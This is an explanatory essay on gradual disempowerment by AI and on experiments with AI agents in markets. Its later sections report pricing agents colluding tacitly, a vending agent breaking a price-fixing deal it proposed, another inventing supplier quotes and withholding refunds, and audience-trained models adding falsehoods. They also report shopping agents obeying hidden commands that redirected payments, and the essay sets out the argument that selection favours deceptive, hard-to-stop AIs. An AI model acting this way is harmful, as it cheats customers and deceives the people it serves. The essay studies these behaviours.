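These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and people who spend their days talking to AI may come to favour giving it more authority. A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power, but they become dependent on the government at a time when it has less need of them.

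In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people answer his worry about the economy by pointing to the state, his worry about the state by pointing to culture, and his worry about culture by pointing back to the economy or the state. The complaint is fair if all three would weaken for the same reason. But three imperfect protections can still be much better than one, and he does not estimate how likely they are to fail together.

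### Comfortable or destitute

Like Barnett, Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and they describe both for each part of society.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are rich, but AI decides how to use most resources | People cannot afford enough food, land or energy |
| State | Public services work well and elections continue, but voters change little | The government treats people as a nuisance or a threat |
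| Culture | Human art thrives in a small corner of a mostly AI-made culture | AI-made culture manipulates people or means nothing to them |

As an example of relative cultural loss, they cite Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence on the countries where these artists live.

Kulveit and his co-authors think even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards what they care about. They also think it could turn into absolute disempowerment, since people need a lot of land and energy to live. Whether people would become destitute is a factual question, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that whether rich people with little power have lost something terrible is partly a moral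 one. It also defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, so a period of weakness would not qualify.

Most of the other premises are empirical. Researchers could in principle find out whether AI becomes cheaper than people in nearly every role, how much human oversight slows an organisation down, whether institutions neglect people they do not need, and whether a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. The oil states provide mixed evidence about neglect, and there is much less evidence about how losses of influence spread.

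*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. If voters already have little control over large companies, they have less influence to lose but are also less able to stop the process.

### What selection favours

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a population of digital minds in which some spend part of their resources on love, humour and art, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Unless these activities also help minds compete, the minds that spend resources on them become an ever smaller share of the population. In his bleakest case, minds replace their parts one after another with more efficient software, until the civilisation is still advanced but nobody in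 it is conscious.

Competition can also make everyone worse off without anyone dying out. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagines a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the owners install one, each earns $700. An owner who then disconnects his filter earns $999 and leaves the others with $699, so the others disconnect theirs too, and eventually everyone earns nothing again.

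Alexander gives four reasons why the whole world is not like this lake. People may have enough spare resources to tolerate some inefficiency. Physical limits restrain competitors, since an employer who never lets workers sleep will get less work from them. Competition sometimes rewards serving people, as when restaurants compete for diners. And people can coordinate, for example by passing a law that requires filters. AI could weaken at least two of these protections, because machines do not need sleep and the best customers might no longer be people.

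Dafoe calls the general danger "value erosion." If something people value trades off against success in competition, strong enough competition will push them to sacrifice it. His examples include privacy and economic equality.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the idea to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can occur without DNA wherever there is variation, inheritance of traits, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems seem to meet these conditions. Companies release many different models, new models reuse the data and methods of successful ones, and users adopt some much more than others. Hendrycks expects this process to favour AIs that gain influence, deceive people when deception is advantageous, and are hard to switch off.

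A small example of such inheritance began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. According to Kulveit and his co-authors, a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. But they note that AI companies now usually prevent this, so people were able to stop a trait they disliked from spreading.

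The results of selection depend on who chooses and what they want, so selection alone does not imply that AIs will become dangerous. Dogs met the same conditions for selection that Hendrycks describes for AIs, and they became friendlier because people bred the ones they liked. Meat chickens also met those conditions, but they came to grow so fast that many could hardly walk. Customers would probably drop an AI that they caught deceiving them. Hendrycks's argument is stronger where buyers cannot detect the deception, or where they want an AI that is good at deceiving other people, as an army might.

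Selection also continues only if no authority can and will stop it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom considers a world with one decision-maker at the top, such as a world government, that could change what competition rewards. His main worry is that this authority might be bad, which would harm the whole civilisation. In a divided world, a state with ruinous policies can at least fall behind its rivals. Competition may therefore both erode some of the things people value and protect them from the worst rulers. The authority needs to cover only the area where the competition takes place. A lake council could solve the fish farmers' problem, but competition between armed states would be much harder to control.

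### Two groups that grow at different rates

Suppose the world consists of two groups with equal wealth. Both use AI, but the cautious group requires people to approve important decisions and grows more slowly as a result. If it grows at rate c and the other group at rate f, its share of total wealth after t years is

s = 1 / (1 + ((1 + f) / (1 + c))ᵗ).

If the cautious group's wealth grows 4 percent a year and the other group's grows 5 percent, the cautious group still has 38 percent of the total after 50 years. If the rates are 20 and 30 percent, it has less than 2 percent, and the other group is about 55 times as rich. The table compares these cases with other ways keeping people in charge might be a disadvantage.

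| Cost to the cautious group | Its growth | The other group's growth | Its share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of its growth | 4% | 5% | 38% |
| One fifth of its growth | 24% | 30% | 9% |
| One third of its growth | 20% | 30% | 1.8% |
| One tenth of its wealth, paid once | 30% | 30% | 47% |
| 1 unit a year, from a starting wealth of 100 | just under 30% | 30% | 49% |

If oversight reduces growth by a fixed fraction, it becomes far more damaging as growth speeds up. Losing a fifth of growth is tolerable in an economy like today's, but in an explosively growing one the cautious group would lose most of its share. A one-off cost does little lasting harm, however fast the economy grows, and a fixed yearly cost soon becomes negligible. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about which of these three kinds of cost is most like the cost of keeping people in charge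 of AI.

Growth of 30 percent a year for fifty years would multiply wealth about 500,000 times, which may be physically impossible. If such growth lasted only ten years, a group whose wealth grew 20 percent a year would still have 31 percent of the wealth. That group could also increase its growth rate by buying shares in the other group's companies, although it would then be profiting from decisions that people no longer control.

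The case with 20 percent growth supports the argument from past progress in one respect, because losing relative power need not hurt anyone. The cautious group's own wealth grows about 9,000-fold in 50 years, so its members could have broad gains beyond anything in history while losing nearly all their relative power. Britain went through a mild version of this. Its share of world output fell from about 9 percent in 1870 to less than 3 percent today, but its people are now far richer and healthier.

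A falling share of wealth could hurt people if they need something that growth does not make more plentiful, such as land. If both groups always spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, the cautious group's share of it would fall from half to less than 2 percent. Its members might have excellent medicine but very little room, unless they already owned land and could refuse to sell it. They would also depend on a neighbour 55 times as rich to leave them alone. Britain's richer rivals still needed workers and trading partners, and Britain could defend itself. We cannot tell from the growth rates alone whether the cautious group would have similar protection.

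### If AI does what its owners want

Critics of Kulveit and his co-authors say that people could stay in charge without giving up much if AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its owner wanted. An owner could tell such an AI to make as much money as possible and ask her only occasionally how to spend it. She would not have to check its decisions, so it could compete on nearly equal terms with an AI that served nobody. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a general form of this idea strategy-stealing. An aligned AI could copy whatever plan a selfish AI would use to gain resources, then give the resources to people.

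Once the economy had grown enough, a very small tax would also pay to keep everyone else alive and comfortable, though the burden would be greater in the early years.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the critics' case more fully in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He points out that human wages could vanish without AIs earning anything, because all the income could go to the people who own the machines. If AIs did earn wages, competition between copies might leave them with only enough to pay for their own computing, and governments could tax any surplus. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, while Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose it altogether.

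Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would lose power. There may be only a few dozen of them, and if AI is aligned, each could ask an honest and extremely capable AI adviser what would happen next. Since the process is gradual, people would also have time to respond. He adds that handing many decisions to aligned AI may even be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

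He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50 percent chance of people gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Neither estimate comes from a model or data, so they are mainly evidence of how much informed people disagree.

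The prospects for broad gains may be much the same whether everyone loses power or only nearly everyone does. Someone without wages, property or political influence would depend on the goodwill of the AI or billionaire in charge.

In comments under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that the critics need to say whose wishes the AI would follow. Companies and governments will own the most capable AIs, and each institution has its own interests. If a government's AI serves the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. He compared the nominal owners of AI to the British king. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how much it collects or what happens to the money.

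Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after a civil war, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to both. This is a good objection, and it suggests that people who can still give orders usually lose power only when someone forces them to. The history of kings may therefore be a better precedent for a violent takeover than for a gradual one.

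The two sides also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to buy entertainment and ideas that are good for them, and expects those who choose badly to lose status as others see the results. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want, so rich consumers are not independent judges of it. Poorly paid people running anonymous social media accounts already influence the opinions of far richer people. One of his co-authors adds that the AIs producing culture might belong to companies in which people merely own shares, and that these companies would compete for clicks.

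The same co-author explained why living on capital might be riskier than it looks. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing else to live on. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, so a failure to protect property would do much more harm than it does today.

Another co-author, in the same discussion, doubted that leaders would protect their power even if they had good advice. Some might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then gave everything to their AI. Those who took the deal would gain an advantage in the meantime, so others would feel pressure to take it too. He also expected safe AI to perform worse than less safe AI, so companies might choose not to align their systems even if they knew how.

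In his original post, Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing scenario for gradual disempowerment. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and people adopt ideologies that justify whatever is profitable. They prefer AIs that flatter them, so honest AIs sell badly. A sensible minority keeps its share of the world's wealth, but that share is under 1 percent. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still doubted that attitudes would change so much.

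The critics are probably right that at least some people would keep control if alignment were cheap and lasting. The argument of Kulveit and his co-authors is stronger if every new generation of AI needs expensive checks, because companies that skip the checks would then grow faster year after year. Their argument also applies better to people who own little than to presidents and chief executives.

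### Law as a limit on competition

Governments have often stopped competition from destroying things that people value. A British mill owner who gave up child labour in 1830 would have had higher costs than his rivals. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce this, so owners who complied had less reason to fear being undercut at home. In the United States, emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew almost fourfold. Rules can also work internationally. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

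A government could likewise require human approval for certain decisions or stop AIs from owning property. It could also provide universal basic capital, and Davidson suggests letting people spend only the income from it.

These precedents refute the claim that competition always wins, but they had some advantages that AI rules might lack. Few companies made ozone-destroying chemicals, and they could develop substitutes at a moderate cost. Using AI without human oversight might be much more profitable, which would give companies and countries more reason to cheat. For this reason, Kulveit and his co-authors expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and warn that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least control.

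Parliament could pass the Factory Act because its members had power over mill owners. If gradual disempowerment is real, people's power to pass such laws would shrink as AI spread, so a law that is feasible early on might be impossible later. This weakens Davidson's point that people can wait for the problem to appear, though they will still understand it better once it does.

### Attempts to measure the process

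Kulveit and his co-authors propose several ways to track human influence. Statisticians could measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular culture people still create. Legal scholars could track whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. None of these measures would show how much influence people need. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI, the concept still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly.

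Research in 2026 has made more progress on individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that it might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really theirs, or to actions that conflicted with their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users tended to rate the potentially distorting conversations more favourably, which is worrying if companies compete for users' approval. The study also describes how effects on individuals could possibly spread to society. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, and if AI distorted the teams' decisions, important work would serve human values less well long before AI did that work by itself.

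*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical model of one person who takes advice from an AI. In simplified notation, its measure of disempowerment at time t is

Dₜ = V(alone) − E[Vₜ].

V(alone) is what the person could have achieved without the AI, and E[Vₜ] is what she can expect to achieve after relying on it, both judged by the goals she started with. If she could have achieved 10 alone and can now expect 7, her disempowerment is 3. If a helpful AI raises her expected result to 12, it is −2, even if she depends on the AI completely. Good results therefore make up for dependence under this measure, which Davidson would probably accept and Kulveit would not. The measure also leaves out changes in what the person wants, so it cannot address the worry about culture.

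Dependence could become hard to reverse if people forget how to do things themselves. In one study, doctors used AI for twelve weeks to help find precancerous growths in the colon. When they then worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found one was 21 percent lower than before. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models such losses by assuming that people need practice and some existing skill to learn, and that they forget what they do not use. In the model, someone with enough skill keeps practising and stays skilled, while someone below a certain level learns too slowly to recover, and their skill collapses. Collapse becomes likely once AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale, but doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserves most human skill. These numbers depend on the model's equations, and nobody has tested them on a whole society.

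According to *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) describes a similar loop in government. Officials hand more decisions to AI because people are slow, people then lose the ability to make those decisions, and handing over the rest becomes harder to resist.

Most such accounts assume that AI keeps improving while human institutions weaken. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress, and the criticism seems reasonable. AI depends on chip factories, power stations and long supply chains, which political unrest could disrupt before AI could run them. If a society neglected its people too early, the resulting unrest might halt the progress that made the neglect possible. That risk would protect people only until AI could maintain its own supplies.

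## Experiments with AI agents in markets

Researchers can put AI agents into small markets, watch whether competition between them helps buyers, and compare the results with experiments on people. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith gave students private limits on what they could pay or accept and let them call out offers. Prices soon settled near the point where supply equals demand. But in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found that two sellers sometimes colluded in the laboratory, while groups of four or five did not.

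### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Most pricing experiments with AI use two firms, a number at which people also struggle to compete. The table shows the temptation each firm faces, calculated from the demand formula in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Each product costs $1 to make. When both firms charge the competitive price, neither can gain by changing its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

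| Prices in one round | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| A undercuts at $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

Firm A earns the most this round by undercutting Firm B, but B will probably cut its price in response. High prices therefore last only if each firm expects to lose more later by cutting its price than it would gain now. High prices hurt customers, who buy about 94 units at the competitive price and 73 at the monopoly price.

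In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that two simple programs could learn to charge more than the competitive price, and to punish a rival's price cut with several rounds of low prices before returning to high ones. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and gradually repeats the ones that have worked best. But training took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a rival could easily exploit the trained programs, so many economists doubted that real firms would use them.

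Large language models need no such training. Fish and her co-authors gave each firm an agent based on GPT-4 and told it to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and could write notes to itself, but it could not send messages to the other agent, and nobody told it that its rival was a machine. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each.

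Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the agents' instructions. The version that stressed profit brought the firms' combined profit close to the monopoly level. The version that mentioned that lower prices increase sales still led to an average price of $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. A businessperson could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

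The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and her co-authors went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set prices again. It set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence of a cause than researchers can usually get from human managers, because they can't replace a manager's thoughts.

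In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model released two months earlier, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was $1.79, and average profit was a little over 40 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, so better reasoning did not restore competition.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 raised prices by 22 percent, and two copies of a newer closed model raised them by 57 percent. Telling the agents to avoid tacit collusion, without saying how, brought prices to almost 30 percent below the study's benchmark. But a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did little by itself to prevent collusion.

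Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested pricing agents in a more competitive market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. The products are identical, so a seller can win every customer by slightly undercutting its rival. Most ordinary learning programs ended up charging close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they received all past prices, including the rival's, and chose a new price every round. Agents that received only a summary of their own profits, and made a plan for the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price.

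The second arrangement is also cheaper to run because it uses the model less often, so some sellers might choose it for that reason. But both kinds of agent earned more than ordinary learning programs while those programs were still learning, which gives sellers a reason to adopt either kind. In markets that mixed different arrangements, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss these patterns.

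Agents can also avoid competing on price by dividing products between them. Agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) did this when they chose how much of several products to sell.

In real markets, high profits attract new sellers, a protection that these experiments leave out. It should matter a lot for T-shirts and much less for flights between two small cities. The law offers weaker protection. American law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but firms that arrive at high prices separately may not have agreed to anything. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Proving that a company broke the law when a model set its prices could still be difficult.

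### Cartels that use email

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, lets them make explicit deals in its Vending-Bench Arena. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email its competitors. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models, and each agent's score was the money it had at the end.

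That round included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to an account quoted by the technology writer Manton Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200.

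Optimists could point out that this cartel did not hold, since every member had a reason to cheat. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. But a customer who pays $2.14 instead of $2.15 saves only a cent, so the benefit to buyers depends on how far prices fall after a truce ends, which these counts do not show.

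The same article describes conduct that competition is supposed to punish. Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers when bargaining, and it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. In a real market, cheated customers can leave bad reviews or sue, and managers who fix prices can go to prison, but an agent scored only on its bank balance has much less to lose.

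Behavior has varied among newer models, with no steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model joined cartels less than its predecessors but performed worse, and found no cases of the deception they had shown. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 bargained deceptively, as earlier models had, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

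These two results fit Hendrycks's worry that competition favours deceptive AIs, but another does not. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while its opponent lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the more honest agent can sometimes win.

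### Training models to win an audience

The models in the Arena had finished training before they competed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked what happens when models are trained through competition. Their title refers to Alexander's essay on the fish farmers. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news.

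For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each explained what they thought of each version and chose one. In the method shown in the table, El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner and to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for false or harmful content.

| Task and model | How often the trained model beat its untrained version | False content before training | False content after training |
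|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In one post, it changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

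The paper's abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them look larger. It sets a 6.3 percent gain in sales beside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent is the rise from 2.3 to 2.6 percent in the table, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. That change is small for one shop but could affect many people on a site with millions of listings. The fall for Llama on social media shows that popularity and falsehood don't always rise together.

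The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and the people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. But neither the simulated buyers nor the real people received the product, so nobody could discover that the silicone was missing and return the case. A seller who depends on repeat customers has a stronger incentive to be honest than the experiment provided. Politicians and anonymous posters often face no such check, so the results for them are more worrying.

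### Agents that shop for people

AI could also help buyers. A person looking for a restaurant rarely phones thirty of them to ask about prices and parking, but an agent could. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers questioned agents for 300 businesses, received offers and paid.

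Under the scoring, a customer got value from an order only if it was met in full. For example, an order that would cost $10 on average was worth $20 to her. If her agent found it for $8, she gained $12. If the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating she had asked for, she lost the $8.

When a perfect search tool gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, most of the stronger models still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right menu, which is roughly what a customer could do if she knew prices but not amenities. So the agents produced gains from trade by finding information that buyers would otherwise lack.

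However, more choice made the results worse. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

The agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If buyers behaved like this, competition would push restaurants to invest in faster computers rather than better food or lower prices, because replying first would gain them more.

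Some agents were easily cheated when businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, but hidden commands often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send all their payments to the business that used them. These are 2025 models, and later ones may well compare offers more thoroughly. The market also started afresh in each run, so agents could not learn to avoid a business that had cheated them.

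### A real shop and a real flea market

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar experiment with real money, in which its model Claude ran a small office shop. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling metal cubes at a loss. With newer models, better tools and a rule to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, the shop had few loss-making weeks. Claude still needed a lot of human help. It was ready to sign a contract for future onion deliveries until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such deals, and it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Its main problem was being too generous to customers, the opposite of what happened in the Arena.

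For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for a week without seeking human approval. In the market where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

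Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence here that agents can arrange trades people are happy with. But the participants were colleagues who volunteered and would meet to swap their things, which probably encouraged good behaviour. Anthropic did not run a market in which people bargained for themselves, so nobody knows whether the agents arranged more trades than the participants would have.

### When one side has a better agent

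Anthropic ran three more versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

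Someone who gets a worse price can still gain from the trade. If a buyer would pay $20 for a chair and a stronger selling agent raises the price from $15 to $17.50, her gain falls from $5 to $2.50. The price gap therefore fits Barnett's picture of people who get a smaller share and still benefit. But people with Opus also completed about two more deals each, so those with Haiku missed some trades.

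People did not seem to notice the difference between the two models. They rated the fairness of the models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Someone who does not know that her agent bargains badly has no reason to replace it. This weakens a standard defence of markets, that customers will leave a bad supplier for a better one. Independent tests could help people choose agents, but wealthier people might still buy the better ones and get better prices on everything else.

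Instructions mattered less than the model did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with a 2025 study by Alex Imas and two co-authors, which found that people's characteristics and how they instruct their agents do affect the results. If that finding holds more widely, people who write poor instructions could get worse deals even if everyone had the same model.

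## Prices, jobs and profits in the AI economy so far

In those experiments, AI agents did the buying and selling. AI is also a product that companies sell, and Andreessen predicted that its makers would compete so fiercely that users would get most of the value. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by late 2026 there were four years of prices, payroll records and company revenues to compare with his prediction.

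### How long a lead lasts

No company has kept a clear lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it a year later. On 7 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead. But the lead has mostly passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models.

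Closed AI models face competition from cheaper open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone with suitable computers can run it or rent it out. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put the best open models a few months to a year behind the best closed ones. On a test of hard science questions, open models offered most of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly had the top scores. In Nordhaus's data, innovators kept only a small share of the gains because rivals copied them, and AI developers seem to have had less time than most innovators before being copied.

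### The price of a given ability

Developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the price per token of models that match GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and performance levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so it is less clear that they will last.

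The price per token can be misleading because many newer models produce long reasoning before they answer. If a model charges a tenth as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the answer costs the same. Gundlach and his co-authors therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value.

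The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Solving about 27 percent of them took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another in December. The later model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

The best results have become more expensive, though. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned longer. People content with last year's ability pay much less for it, which is a broad gain, but people who need the best available pay more. In Anthropic's flea market, people with the stronger agent also got better prices from everyone else.

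*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in prices. It covers the whole market, not only the best bargains. If one model costs $10 all year and a better one launches in June at the same price, $10 buys more even though the first model's price hasn't changed. Zhu counts this as a price cut by combining 21,024 list prices with a scale of ability based on thousands of test scores.

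| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token of reaching a fixed score | 89% to 99.9% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at a fixed score, best-value models | 80% to 90% |
| Zhu, adjusted for ability | List price per token across the market | 40% |
| Zhu, same models over time | List price per token of each existing model | 7% |

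Zhu's estimate of a 40 percent fall from January 2025 to July 2026 is uncertain, with a statistical margin of 10 to 59 percent. Leaving out six tests that some models may have seen during training lowers the central estimate to 29 percent. All of the fall came from better models going on sale at similar prices, and half of it came in two months, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no measurable fall from January to July 2026, but seven months are too few to tell whether this is a pause between two steps or the start of a slower period.

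Researchers also disagree about whether the price of a completed task is still falling. Zhu reported a result on this in the first version of the paper, from August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. Two of the three revised series rise and one falls, but the margins of error are so wide that the true trend in each could be the opposite. The main problem is that the data count the tokens each model uses only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu cannot test this, because the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in their study. Emberson and Roodman's estimate may well be right for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but many buyers do not.

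Competition explains part of these price falls. Companies that rent out the same open model cannot charge much above cost, so the price of open models mostly follows technical progress. Prices of closed models fell somewhat faster, which suggests that their makers also had to accept lower profit margins. In Gundlach et al.'s breakdown, lower margins had a smaller effect than better algorithms, which alone cut costs about threefold a year. But the breakdown probably understates the effect of competition, because a monopolist with the same algorithms could have kept its prices high and taken the savings as profit.

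### What users say AI is worth

Low prices help people only if they value what they buy. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a payment, which was set randomly for each person between $1 and $500. The share who refuse each amount shows how many people value the tools at more than that amount. If 30 percent refuse $100, for example, then about 30 percent value a month of access at more than $100.

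In March 2026, the average value of generative AI per user was $124.50 a month. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a third survey put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the value per user had fallen slightly.

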